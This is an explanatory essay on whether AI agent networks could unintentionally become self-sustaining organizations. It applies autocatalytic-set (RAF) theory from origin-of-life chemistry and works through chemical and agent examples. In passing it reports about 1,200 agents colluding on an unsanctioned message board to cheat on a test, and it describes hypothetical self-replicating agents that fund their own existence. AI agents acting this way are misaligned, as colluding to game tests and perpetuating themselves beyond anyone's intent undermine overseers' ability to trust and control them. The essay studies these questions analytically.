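# Could self-perpetuating organizations arise unintentionally among interacting AI agents?

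## What would count as a self-perpetuating organization of AI agents

A self-perpetuating organization of AI agents would be a group of AI programs that keeps replacing its own working parts, and whose roles and work habits continue after the individual programs stop. People could build one deliberately, or it might form as a by-product when many agents do ordinary work on material that other agents have left behind. The theory closest to this second possibility comes from research on the origin of life, where chemists and mathematicians have studied how a set of molecules can sustain itself even though none of them copies itself. Whether the theory applies to software is disputed.

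### Agents, tool calls and artifacts

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and can read, write and act over many steps. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format for an action such as running a command, searching the web or saving a file. Software around the model detects the request, carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then produces its next step. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same cycle for agents that write software, where the loop runs until the task counts as complete.

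Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent products and includes only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and had write access to a computer. Write access matters most here because it lets an agent make changes that remain after it stops running.

An artifact is anything an agent leaves behind that another agent can use, such as a file, a message, a script or an index. An early Google specification for communication between agents defined the word more narrowly, as an output that an agent generates as the result of a task. The broader meaning fits better here because a stray note or a half-finished script can shape later work as much as a finished product can. Artifacts also tend to outlast agents. An agent's run usually ends when its task ends or when the accumulated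 text fills the context window, the limited amount that a model can take in at once, but the files remain.

### How agents come to use one another's outputs

Shared files are the simplest way for agents to pass information to other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post, describes a lead agent that divides a question among several subagents. Anthropic recommends that subagents save their results in external storage and pass back only a reference, so that information isn't lost when results are retold. The post also describes an agent that tried a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. Many projects also keep a file named AGENTS.md, with conventions and instructions for any agent that works on them.

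Message channels are a second route. The magazine Shaastra reports that 15 agents share a group chat in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, and that each agent adds a summary to its own memory document after every session. Moltbook, a discussion site only for agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch, according to *Agents of Chaos*. The number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents read or used one another's posts.

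Researchers have better measurements for code repositories, where programmers store and revise shared software. A contributor there offers a change as a "pull request", which others can discuss and merge. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a figure from the hosting company GitHub of more than 17 million pull requests a month from agents in June 2026. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identifies 2.83 million agent-written pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 and reports that 8.8% received at least one review from an AI product. Only 1.6% received one from a different product than the one that wrote the change, but the number of such pull requests rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. These figures are lower bounds. They show that agents work on agents' output, but people may have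 reviewed the same changes as well.

Finally, one agent can hand work directly to another. The main open standard for this is Agent2Agent, or A2A. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents can then delegate tasks to it "without a human brokering the handoff", according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation says more than 150 organizations support the standard, whose first stable version appeared in March 2026. Staufer and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 only 6 of their 30 products supported A2A, while 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects agents to tools.

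An agent ecosystem is a group of many agents that have different tasks or owners and can use one another's outputs. The term is looser than "agentic AI", which the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally uses to mean a system of several coordinated agents. An ecosystem needs no coordinator, and its members may have no common purpose.

### Three tests

Three tests distinguish a self-perpetuating organization of AI agents from an agent ecosystem that stays active for years without being an organization, and from an organization that lasts for years because its owners maintain it.

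A network passes the renewal test if its own activity replaces the agents and artifacts it loses. It may rely on outside supplies, such as paid computing time or a stream of new tasks, much as an animal relies on food. It fails if outsiders have to restore the files and restart the agents each time something breaks.

A network passes the succession test if a role, such as keeping an index up to date or checking other agents' code, continues after the agent that filled it is gone. Software engineers already arrange small successions of this kind. For example, Anthropic describes agents that start fresh subagents as they approach the limit of their context window and carefully hand the work over to them.

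Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on three families of models, so a new agent, unlike a new member of a human organization, may behave like its predecessor only because both run the same model on the same instructions. In that case, nothing has passed between them. Succession in a meaningful sense requires the practice to pass through artifacts or messages. One could test this by removing the notes that earlier agents left and seeing whether new agents resume the practice anyway. If they do, the practice comes from the model or its instructions.

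A network passes the independence test if it would continue even if no one wanted the network as a whole to last, provided that people went on with their separate tasks. A company that pays for computing time to get its invoices processed may help sustain such a network without intending it to last.

A network's persistence is unintentional if no person or agent set up or altered the network in order to keep it going. It can be unintentional even if people designed the agents and chose their tasks, and even if the agents have goals. For example, an agent may save a script because it will help the next agent finish a job.

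A network of AI agents could also form unintentionally and later be deliberately preserved by people or AI agents. Similarly, a town may grow up at a river crossing without a founder and later acquire a council that works hard to preserve it. The network's origin would still be unintentional, but it would pass the independence test only if it could persist without its defenders' efforts.

### Four hard cases

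| Case | Renewal | Succession | Independence | Did someone design the persistence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business firm | Passes | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| Computer worm | Passes | Fails | Passes | Yes |
| Two chatbots answering each other | Fails | Fails | Passes | No |
| Software package registry | In part | Passes | Fails | Yes |

A business firm uses its revenue to hire staff and buy equipment, and the post of accountant outlasts any particular accountant. Just as a firm recruits people it did not make, an organization of agents should not have to train its own language models. It would only have to bring about new runs of models that someone else supplies. A firm fails the independence condition because its owners and directors work to keep it going, and the law gives them the means. A large company with scattered shareholders, each interested only in returns, comes closer to meeting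 the condition, though keeping the company going is still part of its directors' job.

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Once released, it needs no further support from anyone, and new copies replace those that administrators delete. But a worm has no roles for successors to take over, because every copy does the whole job. Its persistence is also intentional, since it was designed to spread.

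Two chatbots can answer each other indefinitely if a program feeds each reply to the other side. The exchange renews only its messages. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model is inactive until something calls it. If the connecting program crashes, nothing in the conversation can restart it, and if one chatbot disappears, no other takes its place. The exchange passes the independence test only because it may keep running when people neglect to stop it.

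The package registry is the most instructive of the four. A registry is a public store, such as npm for the JavaScript language, from which programmers' tools download reusable pieces of software. Packages depend on other packages, and developers use existing packages to build and test new ones, so the contents partly renew themselves. A widely used package often passes from one maintainer to another. The registry itself fails the independence test, because an operator pays for the servers and intends to keep them running. But each maintainer may care only about one package, and the network of dependencies persists without anyone managing it as a whole. If agents came to do most of the writing, testing and maintaining, that network would be a plausible place to look for an organization that passes all three tests. People still control access. Treude and Baltes found that projects most often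 reported adopting restrictions on outside contributions in response to agents, and the compiler project LLVM bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval.

### Self-replication, collusion and autopoiesis

Self-replication means that a single agent or other item produces copies of itself. The essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes hypothetical agents that earn money, pay for their own existence and leave thousands of descendants. Those descendants would form a lineage, but they might not divide roles among themselves as an organization does. An organization could also perpetuate itself without any agent copying itself, for example if its members produced one another. A safeguard that detects only self-copying agents would miss such a network.

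Collusion is coordination among agents against the interests or rules of somebody else, usually in secret. Whether agents are colluding depends on what they are doing together, and collusion can end within minutes. Greenblatt (2026) reports that some 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to help one another cheat on a test. This was coordination whether or not the group could have kept itself going. A self-perpetuating organization might operate openly and break no rules.

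The closest established concept is autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s for systems that make their own parts. Their model was the living cell, whose chemistry produces the molecules that carry on that chemistry, including the membrane that holds the cell together. The standard contrast is a car factory, which produces cars rather than its own parts. Autopoiesis is stricter than the renewal test because it requires a system to produce a boundary that marks it off as a unit. An agent network spread over several companies' servers may not have such a boundary. Autopoiesis does not, however, require roles to pass from one holder to another. Nisioti and colleagues divide the study of artificial life into two traditions, one concerned with how systems maintain themselves under disturbance and the other with multiplication, variation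 and heredity. They place autopoiesis in the first, where the three tests also belong.

### Kauffman's idea and the argument from it

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed in 1971 that a set of molecules could reproduce as a whole. Hordijk's *A History of Autocatalytic Sets* traces the proposal to an appendix in which Kauffman wrote, "No molecule need catalyze its own formation". A catalyst makes a transformation happen far more readily without being used up. Suppose molecule A speeds up the making of B from simple ingredients, and B speeds up the making of A. Neither molecule copies itself, but together they make more of both as long as the ingredients keep coming.

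In 1994, chemists produced a small example with two strands of genetic material that helped each other form. The chemists supplied three-letter fragments, and each six-letter strand held the other's fragments in place while they joined. Kauffman made the larger claim that the molecules don't have to be chosen so carefully, because once a collection of potential catalysts is varied enough, some part of it will very probably form a mutually supporting set.

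An artifact can act as a catalyst among agents. For example, the rewritten tool description at Anthropic made later work much faster, and reading it didn't use it up. But Anthropic had set up that improvement on purpose, and the benefit went only one way, from the description to the later work. In a loop, the benefit would also have to go back the other way. For instance, a test script might help agents repair a shared library, while the library helped them rebuild the test script whenever it stopped working. The files and agents in this loop don't copy themselves.

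The argument for an unintended organization then runs as follows.

1. Agents make one another's inputs.
2. When enough of the things that agents make also help in making others, an autocatalytic set is likely to exist among them: a set of production steps that can all start from outside supplies, each with a catalyst that the surroundings or the set itself provides.
3. Such a set can persist if it produces its parts at least as fast as it loses them.
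4. Nothing in premises 1 to 3 requires anyone to intend the result.

If all four hold, a network of agents could come to sustain itself although nobody designed it to.

The support for these premises is uneven. Observations support premise 1, though the low share of cross-product reviews suggests that much of the traffic still stays within single products. Premise 2 rests on mathematical results about model chemistries in which catalysts are assigned to reactions at random. The biochemist Shneior Lifson objected in 1997 that Kauffman had let each molecule catalyse an unrealistically large number of reactions. Applying the result to agents is a further inference. Hordijk (2013), in *Autocatalytic Sets*, called the extension to social systems such as the economy "still speculative". An earlier proposal, *Reaction Networks as a Formal Mechanism* (2005), treated the subsystems it could identify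 in social models only as candidates for self-sustaining systems.

Premise 3 states a condition that many sets may not meet. Kauffman himself, with the physicists Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard, warned in 1986 that competition for resources can leave some members of a set so scarce that they are effectively absent. Deleted files, expired accounts and exhausted budgets could likewise leave some agents effectively absent. Premise 4 is the easiest to accept, but it only concerns what persistence requires and does not rule out intervention by people who notice an unwanted network.

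The four premises lead at most to a self-sustaining network, which would satisfy renewal and perhaps independence, but they do not mention roles. Concluding that an organization would arise also requires showing that agents adopt practices from what their predecessors left and keep following them once those predecessors are gone.

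## The exact definition of an autocatalytic set and how to find one

Finding out whether an autocatalytic set exists among AI agents requires an exact test that can be run on a network, and mathematicians have worked one out for chemistry. They call an autocatalytic set a RAF, short for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated". The definition doesn't depend on molecules. Steel and Hordijk (2018) point out in *Tractable Models of Self-Sustaining Autocatalytic Networks* that a "reaction" can be any process that turns items into new items, with other items as catalysts. Chemical examples are still the easiest to follow.

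### Items, reactions, catalysts and food

A catalytic reaction system has four parts:

- X, the set of items, which in chemistry are types of molecule;
- R, the set of reactions, each of which turns some items (its inputs) into other items (its products);
- C, the set of catalysis pairs, where the pair (x, r) belongs to C if item x catalyses reaction r;
- F, the food set, which contains the items in X that the surroundings supply.

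The system records types, not quantities, so an item is either obtainable or not. It also records which reactions are possible, even if they have never happened.

The definition of a RAF relies on closure. The closure of the food set F under a set of reactions R′, written cl(R′), is F plus everything those reactions can make from it. To compute it, we start with F and add the products of every reaction in R′ whose inputs are all present, whether or not its catalysts are. We then repeat this with the enlarged collection until a round adds nothing new.

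Steel, Hordijk and Smith (2012), in *Minimal autocatalytic networks*, define a RAF as a non-empty set of reactions R′ that meets two conditions. In symbols, with ρ(r) for the inputs of reaction r:

- **Food-generated:** ρ(r) ⊆ cl(R′) for every r in R′. In words, the set can make every input it needs, starting from food alone.
- **Reflexively autocatalytic:** for every r in R′ there is an item x in cl(R′) with (x, r) ∈ C. In words, every reaction has at least one catalyst that is either food or something the set can make.

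The food-generated condition requires that the set be able to make every input starting from food, not just that each input be the product of some reaction in the set. Suppose that making A requires B as an input, and making B requires A. Reactions in the set produce both, but neither reaction can go first, so the set can't make either item from food. A loop of catalysts doesn't have this problem because, as Steel and colleagues explain, a reaction can still proceed at a lower rate without its catalyst, but can't take place at all without one of its inputs. Similarly, an agent may still translate a document slowly without a helpful script, but it can't translate a document that doesn't exist.

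### The algorithm, run by hand

A network of 100 reactions has more than 10³⁰ subsets, so nobody could check each of them against the two conditions. The standard algorithm avoids this search by starting with all the reactions and removing the ones that can't belong to any RAF:

1. Compute the closure of the food set under the reactions that remain.
2. Delete every reaction that has an input outside the closure or no catalyst inside it.
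3. If step 2 deleted anything, return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

Any reactions that remain form the maxRAF, the largest RAF in the network. If none remain, the network contains no RAF.

In this small example, molecules are strings of 0s and 1s, which stand for chains of two kinds of building block. Each reaction joins two chains end to end. The food set contains all chains of one or two blocks: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Reactions r1 to r3 in the table come from an example in Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2012), *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets*. Reactions r4 and r5 are additions that give the algorithm something to delete.

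| Reaction | Inputs and product | Catalyst | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 10 + 0 → 100 | 01100 | Stays |
| r2 | 01 + 100 → 01100 | 0 | Stays |
| r3 | 10 + 1 → 101 | 0 | Stays |
| r4 | 00 + 11 → 0011 | 111 | Deleted in round 1 |
| r5 | 0011 + 1 → 00111 | 0 | Deleted in round 2 |

In round 1, r1, r3 and r4 need only food as inputs, so they add 100, 101 and 0011 to the closure. Those products allow r2 and r5 to add 01100 and 00111. All five reactions now have their inputs. But r4's catalyst, 111, is not food and no reaction makes it, so the algorithm deletes r4.

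In round 2, no remaining reaction makes 0011, which r5 needs as an input, so the algorithm deletes r5 too. In round 3, the closure consists of the food plus 100, 101 and 01100. This includes everything the three remaining reactions need, so the algorithm stops. The maxRAF is {r1, r2, r3}.

### Why the algorithm works and how fast it is

The algorithm always stops because every round except the last deletes at least one reaction, and the network has only finitely many.

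*Algorithms for detecting and analysing autocatalytic sets* (Hordijk, Smith and Steel, 2015) gives a short proof that the result contains every other RAF in the network. Let M be any RAF in the network. All of M's reactions are present at the start. As long as they are, the closure contains everything that M can make from food, because extra reactions can add items to a closure but never remove any. Each reaction in M therefore has its inputs and a catalyst in the closure, so step 2 never deletes it, and the final set contains all of M. The final set is also a RAF itself, since step 2 would otherwise have deleted something more.

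The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. There can't be many more rounds than there are reactions, and each round needs only one closure. Hordijk and colleagues give a worst-case running time proportional to |R|² log |R|, where |R| is the number of reactions. At that rate, doubling the number of reactions makes the algorithm take a little over four times as long.

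The algorithm is slow on a long chain of reactions if each molecule catalyses the step just before the one that makes it and the last step has no catalyst. Deleting the last step removes the catalyst of the step before it, so the algorithm deletes only one reaction per round. On a chain of 10,000 steps, the basic algorithm took 23.3 seconds. A modified version took 4.9 seconds by making a quicker check before it computed any closure. Real chemical networks have taken much less time, around 30 milliseconds for the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*.

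Computing power is therefore unlikely to limit a search for RAFs. It is harder to get an accurate list of catalysis pairs, which the algorithm needs to give a correct answer. Hordijk and colleagues note that little is known about how catalysis is distributed in real chemical systems and that it is hard to predict.

### Sets that need a slow start

Reactions r1 and r2 depend on each other. The catalyst for r1 is 01100, which only r2 makes, and r2 needs 100, which only r1 makes. So r1 has to happen at least once without its catalyst, which is slow. Then r2 can make some 01100, and from then on both reactions have their catalysts. The algorithm accepts the pair because it computes the closure without considering catalysts.

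A constructively autocatalytic set, or CAF, is a RAF that needs no such event because its reactions can occur in an order that gives each one all its inputs and at least one catalyst before it first runs. Reaction r3 is a CAF on its own, since its inputs and catalyst are all food. The pair r1 and r2 is a RAF but not a CAF.

Steel and colleagues consider the stricter requirement unnecessary in chemistry, where reactions can generally proceed slowly without a catalyst. Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis*, add that the requirement fits poorly with Kauffman's picture of how life began, because small molecules would have to catalyse the making of larger ones. They also argue that autocatalytic sets can evolve, at least to some extent, because some catalysts may appear late.

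However, the RAF definition doesn't limit how long the first uncatalysed reaction may take. Even if it would take a billion years, the algorithm still reports a RAF, although the set would never form in practice. When uncatalysed reactions are that slow, the CAF definition is more useful.

### Irreducible sets and the hard questions

An irreducible RAF is one that contains no smaller RAF. The example has two, {r1, r2} and {r3}. To find one in a larger network, we remove a reaction from the maxRAF and run the algorithm on the rest. If a RAF remains, we continue with it; otherwise, we put the reaction back and try the next one. When no reactions are left to try, the remaining set is irreducible. This procedure also takes polynomial time, but removing the reactions in a different order can lead to a different irreducible RAF.

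A network may contain an enormous number of irreducible RAFs. Hordijk and colleagues sampled 50,000 from each of 20 randomly generated networks whose maxRAFs had 375 reactions on average. In most of the networks, all 50,000 were different. If a network had contained only a few million, some repeats would have been almost certain, just as two people in a large enough room almost certainly share a birthday. They concluded that most of these networks probably contained at least 250 million irreducible RAFs. In a smaller sample, two irreducible RAFs from the same network shared about half their reactions on average. So a network may have no single minimal self-sustaining part.

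Finding the smallest RAF is much harder than finding the largest. Steel and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof shows how to rewrite any case of a well-known hard problem as a search for a smallest RAF. That problem is to choose the fewest points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them.

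This result concerns the worst case, and the problem is easy for some kinds of network. Steel and Hordijk studied systems in which every reaction uses only food as inputs. If no food item is a catalyst, the smallest RAF in such a system is the shortest loop of reactions in which each makes a catalyst for the next, and shortest loops can be found quickly. *Self-generating autocatalytic networks* (Huson, Xavier and Steel, 2024) gives further polynomial-time algorithms for questions about minimal RAFs and extends the theory to reactions that need several catalysts at once or none at all.

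Inhibition, in which an item blocks a reaction, makes even deciding whether a RAF exists hard. Nothing in a RAF's closure may then block any of its reactions. The proof that the algorithm works relied on extra reactions being harmless, but with inhibition an extra reaction might produce an inhibitor. Hordijk and colleagues report that finding an uninhibited RAF is NP-hard in general.

They also give a method that works when there are few inhibitors. It starts with a group of inhibitors that the set will have to do without. It deletes every reaction that makes one of them and every reaction that any other inhibitor would block, then runs the usual algorithm. Repeating this for every possible group will find an uninhibited RAF if there is one. With 10 inhibitors this takes at most 1,024 runs, but with 50 it could take more than 10¹⁵.

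Taking reaction rates into account makes the search similarly hard. *Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network* (Smith, Steel and Hordijk, 2014) shows that determining whether a network contains a RAF that is viable at given rates is NP-complete. As a practical compromise, the paper suggests finding RAFs with the fast algorithm and then checking them against whatever is known about rates and inhibition.

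### A definition that counts amounts

Chemists use another definition, stoichiometric autocatalysis, which takes into account how much of each item the reactions make and use. For a chosen set of items and reactions, a matrix S has a row for each item and a column for each reaction. Each entry is the amount of the item that the reaction makes minus the amount it uses. The set is stoichiometrically autocatalytic if it meets two conditions. First, each reaction takes in at least one of the chosen items, possibly as a catalyst, and gives out at least one. Second, there are positive reaction rates v at which every chosen item increases (Sv > 0).

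Reactions r1 and r2 pass this test for the items 100 and 01100:

| Item | r1 | r2 | Net change if r1 runs twice and r2 once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 01100 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Reaction r3 fails because its product, 101, does not help make more 101, and the amount of its catalyst never changes. Yet r3 counts as a RAF on its own, because the surroundings supply its reactants and catalyst.

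This matters for any claim that a RAF exists among AI agents, because a job may satisfy the RAF definition without supporting itself in any interesting sense if people supply both its materials and its tools. To rule this out, it is enough to show that at least one reaction in the RAF can't get its first catalyst without an uncatalysed event. Such a RAF is not a CAF, and Golnik and colleagues proved that every RAF that is not itself a CAF contains a stoichiometrically autocatalytic part, meaning a loop that can amplify itself.

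The RAF definition leaves out amounts, but this does less harm than one might expect. *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis* (Golnik, Gatter and colleagues, September 2026) proves that for any food-generated set, there are some rates at which every non-food item increases. Roughly speaking, the early reactions only have to run fast enough to keep the later ones supplied. But the proof allows any rates and assumes unlimited food, so it doesn't show that a real network would run at suitable rates.

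The September paper is mainly about what counts as minimal. An autocatalytic core is a stoichiometrically autocatalytic network that contains no smaller one, which makes it the natural counterpart of an irreducible RAF. But a single irreducible RAF can contain many cores. In randomly generated networks, Golnik and colleagues found as many as 5,000 in one irreducible RAF of about 50 reactions. They also constructed a family of irreducible RAFs in which every reaction has two alternative catalysts and the number of cores grows exponentially, reaching 1,058 with only ten reactions.

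A network can also have many irreducible RAFs but only one core. Suppose many foods can each be turned into the same intermediate item, and one further reaction turns that item into the catalyst for all of these reactions. Each food then has its own irreducible RAF, but they all share one core, the reaction that makes the catalyst. Counting irreducible RAFs would make the network seem to have many independent ways to sustain itself, even though they all depend on that one reaction.

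Some networks that are not RAFs could also maintain themselves. Steel and colleagues compare RAFs with the "organisations" of chemical organisation theory, which only have to make each item at least as fast as they use it. In one of their examples, three reactions form a ring, and each needs a product of another as an input. The ring can keep going once all the items are present, but it could never have formed from food alone, so the RAF algorithm deletes all three reactions. For the same reason, the algorithm could miss a network of agents that has maintained itself since someone started it with a one-off contribution. The RAF definition is the right one for testing whether a network could form from its ordinary supplies, but not for finding every network that could last.

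### Autocatalytic sets in real chemistry

The best laboratory evidence comes from RNA, a relative of DNA that can act as a catalyst as well as carry genetic information. *Autocatalytic Sets and Biological Specificity* (Hordijk, Wills and Steel, 2013) describes a 2012 experiment by Vaidya and colleagues in which autocatalytic sets formed spontaneously among catalytic RNA molecules. A RAF model of the experiment reproduced its main results. The system had only 16 reactions and contained smaller RAFs. Steel and colleagues attribute such small sets partly to the high rate of catalysis among these molecules. The experiment therefore shows that good catalysts can form a RAF, but it doesn't show how easily poor ones would.

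The largest example is the metabolic network of the bacterium *E. coli*. According to *Autocatalytic sets in E. coli metabolism* (2015), the network's maxRAF contains 1,787 of its 1,826 reactions, or 98%. The network is a CAF, and so can start up from the food set alone, only if that set includes ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, or an equivalent. A bacterium doesn't have to make its first ATP from scratch, because it inherits a supply when its parent cell divides.

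*E. coli* shows that a RAF can be very large and part of a lineage that has lasted billions of years. It is weaker evidence about how RAFs originate, because natural selection has shaped the bacterium's metabolism over that time.

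## Describing a network of agents and tools as a reaction network

The RAF algorithm works on lists of items, reactions, catalysts and food, and the lists need not describe chemistry. Hordijk and Steel (2012), in *Autocatalytic Sets Extended*, proved that the same procedure works in any setting where adding members to a group never reduces what is available to the others. In their toy economy, a group of people is viable if each of them can afford every good they need from someone in the group, and the algorithm finds the largest viable group. The example assumes that sellers never run out, so new buyers never deprive existing ones. Agents that share a fixed budget would not strictly meet this condition, because one job can use up computing time that another needs.

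Apart from that, there is no mathematical obstacle to running the algorithm on a network of AI agents. The dispute is over whether the lists would describe agents well enough for the result to be meaningful.

### The translation

| In chemistry | Among agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | An artifact, or something supplied from outside | A document index |
| Reaction | A transformation: one or more agent steps that turn inputs into an output | Building the index |
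| Input | Something the transformation can't happen without | The pages to be indexed |
| Catalyst | A tool, instruction or permission that makes the transformation happen far more readily and is not used up | A search script |
| Food set | What the surroundings supply | Paid computing time, new tasks, web text |
| Closure | Everything that a given set of transformations could make from the food | The index, and whatever agents can make with it |

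The table leaves out the agents because an agent is a run of a language model, which corresponds to a reaction taking place rather than to a molecule. Only the artifacts remain between runs. An autocatalytic set of this kind could therefore last for years even if each agent in it ran for only an hour.

As in chemistry, a step is impossible without its inputs but only slow or unreliable without a catalyst. By this test, a permission can be either an input or a catalyst. For example, a password is an input if an agent can't publish anything without it, while permission to install software is a catalyst if the agent would just take longer without it.

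Agents can make catalysts as well as use them. The survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025) describes several systems in which models write their own tools. In one of them, LATM, some models make tools and the system stores them for other models to reuse. People designed that division of labour, but it shows that the products of some agent steps can speed up other steps, which any autocatalytic set among agents would require.

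### A worked example

Suppose a software company uses agents to help with customer support. The food set contains M (paid access to a language model), W (web pages) and T (customer tickets). The agents can carry out five steps.

| Step | Inputs and output | Catalyst | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | M + W → D, a document index | S | Stays |
| r2 | M + D + T → S, a search script | Q | Stays |
| r3 | M + S + W → Q, a test suite | D | Stays |
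| r4 | M + Q + K → P, a software release | D | Deleted in round 1 |
| r5 | M + T → N, a newsletter | H | Deleted in round 1 |

K is a human approval and H is a human editor. Neither is in the food set, and no step makes either of them.

In round 1, the algorithm works out what the agents could make from food, ignoring catalysts. They could make the index D and the newsletter N straight away. They could then use the index and the tickets to write the search script S, and use the script to write the test suite Q. They could not make the release, because K is missing. The algorithm therefore deletes r4, which lacks an input, and r5, which lacks a catalyst.

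In round 2, the closure contains M, W, T, D, S and Q. Each of the three remaining steps has its inputs and catalyst in the closure, so the algorithm stops, and the maxRAF is {r1, r2, r3}. It is irreducible because removing any one of these steps leaves the others without a required input or catalyst.

The loop still has to start. At first only the food exists, so only r1 has its inputs, and its catalyst, the script S, is missing. An agent might build the index slowly without the script. But r2 would then lack its catalyst, the tests Q, and r3 would lack its input S, so an agent would also have to write the script without tests. If agents can rarely complete both steps without these catalysts, a person must start the loop.

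One search script (S) is enough to start the loop. With it, r1 can make the index, r3 can use the script and the index to make the test suite, and r2 can then produce new scripts. No other single artifact can start the loop, because with only an index, r2 lacks tests and r3 lacks a script, and with only a test suite, r1 lacks its catalyst, S. The person who writes the script may only want to answer tickets faster and not know that it completes a loop.

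The loop needs this kind of start, so it is not a CAF. The theorem of Golnik and colleagues then implies that it contains a part that can amplify itself.

The result depends on judgements about what counts as food and whether S is a catalyst or an input of r1. If a manager approves every release without reading it, K is in effect part of the food set, and r4 joins the maxRAF. If the agents couldn't build the index without the script, S would be an input, nothing in the loop could be made from food, and the algorithm would find no RAF. The agents would still work in the same way, though, once someone had written the first script.

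### If the language model counts as a catalyst

The most serious objection to this translation is that the language model itself is a catalyst in the food set. It fits the definition of a catalyst because it makes indexing, scripting, testing and newsletter writing far easier and isn't used up, even though paid access to it runs out. It belongs to the food set because an outside company supplies it. Treating M as an input doesn't answer the objection, because Golnik and colleagues point out that the RAF framework allows one item to be both an input and a catalyst of the same reaction.

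If M catalyses all five steps, r5 now survives because its inputs and catalyst are all food. Step r4 still drops out because K is missing. The maxRAF becomes {r1, r2, r3, r5}, and r1 and r5 are each a RAF on their own.

If some food item catalyses every step, the catalysis condition excludes nothing, and the maxRAF is everything the agents could do with what they receive. Even a single agent that summarises web pages for a paying customer would qualify as an autocatalytic set. RAFs would then certainly exist among AI agents, but their existence would be no evidence that the agents' products support one another.

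A milder version of this problem appears in economic modelling. Hordijk and Kauffman (2022), in *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, simulated an economy in which goods help to produce other goods. They allowed the initial goods, the food set, to act as catalysts. Some new goods then needed only initial goods, so each formed a one-step RAF, and searches for irreducible RAFs always found these trivial ones. In a further run, they barred the initial goods from acting as catalysts, and the 100 irreducible RAFs they sampled had between about 360 and 470 steps each, out of 1,101 in the maxRAF.

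The same ban would restore {r1, r2, r3} in the support example, but it is too strict for general use because real agents rely on bought tools. If r3's only catalyst were a commercial testing program, the ban would delete r3, and then r2 and r1 would lose their catalysts too. *Autocatalytic Sets and the Origin of Life* (Hordijk, Hein and Steel, 2010) includes a less strict rule in its list of possible refinements of the theory, requiring that food items not be the only catalysts for all the reactions.

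A better reply is to treat the model as part of the general conditions, like the temperature in a flask, and ask which specific tools, permissions or instructions each step also needs. A catalyst is then something that makes a step happen far more readily when the model stays the same.

Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) address a similar difficulty in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*. They define a catalyst as anything that leads to better outputs when added to the inputs. They admit that this definition is loose enough to include gravity, since office workers couldn't do their jobs without it. They respond that some catalysts are more useful to identify than others, depending on factors such as whether they can be reused or transferred and how many resources they take to store and use.

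Given this reply, one can measure a search script's catalytic effect by keeping the model and the task the same and comparing how long the work takes, and how often it succeeds, with and without the script. Anthropic made a roughly similar measurement when it timed agents that used the rewritten tool description.

The weakness of the reply is that its answer depends on which model the agents use. Suppose a stronger model can build the index just as quickly without the script. S is then no longer a catalyst for r1, so the algorithm deletes r1 and then the rest of the loop, even though the agents work better than before. The theory can avoid this by letting some steps proceed without a catalyst, another of the refinements in *Autocatalytic Sets and the Origin of Life*. But as models improve, more steps will be of this kind, and the test will come closer to checking only whether each step's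 inputs can be supplied, so the objection regains its force.

Another option is to accept that the model catalyses everything and ask what remains outside the closure. In the example, K remains outside, because the agents can't release software until a person approves it, however good the model is. This approach helps identify what a network depends on, but it can't show that the network's products support one another, because it can't distinguish the loop of r1, r2 and r3 from the newsletter.

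The tool-by-tool approach is therefore the relevant one for asking whether agents could form a self-sustaining network by accident. A claim to have found a RAF among agents should be taken seriously only if someone has measured how much each catalyst helps and compared the result with a threshold chosen in advance.

### Information, quality and choice

Agents' actions also differ from chemical reactions in that they don't always use up their inputs. Reading a file, for instance, leaves it intact. In the example, tickets get closed and paid access runs out, but any number of steps can use the same index. The RAF definition covers both cases because it ignores quantities.

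Molecules fail by breaking down, but a file such as an index can survive unchanged and become useless because the pages it covers have changed. A network that keeps last year's index has not renewed it, so the item on the list should be something like "an index that covers this month's pages".

Agents can also alter a tool while using it. In *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture*, Gabora and Steel (2017) met a similar problem when they applied RAF theory to human thought. If someone remembers a falling rock denting a piece of wood, the memory may change their ideas of both the rock and the wood. Gabora and Steel therefore use attention to distinguish the reactant from the catalyst. The reactant is usually what the person is thinking about, and the catalyst is what allows it to lead to a new thought. For agents, it seems simpler to treat an edited script as a new item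 and check whether it still helps.

Quality is harder to handle. Two molecules of the same type are interchangeable, but one test suite may catch most faults and another almost none. The list must therefore define an artifact by what it can do, and someone has to set the standard. Zhang and colleagues make this explicit by defining a catalyst relative to a "verifier" who judges the outputs. In a loop like r1 to r3, where the agents' own products serve as checks, errors could also circulate. A poor index could lead to a poor script, and the script to tests that miss the fault, yet the algorithm would still report a RAF.

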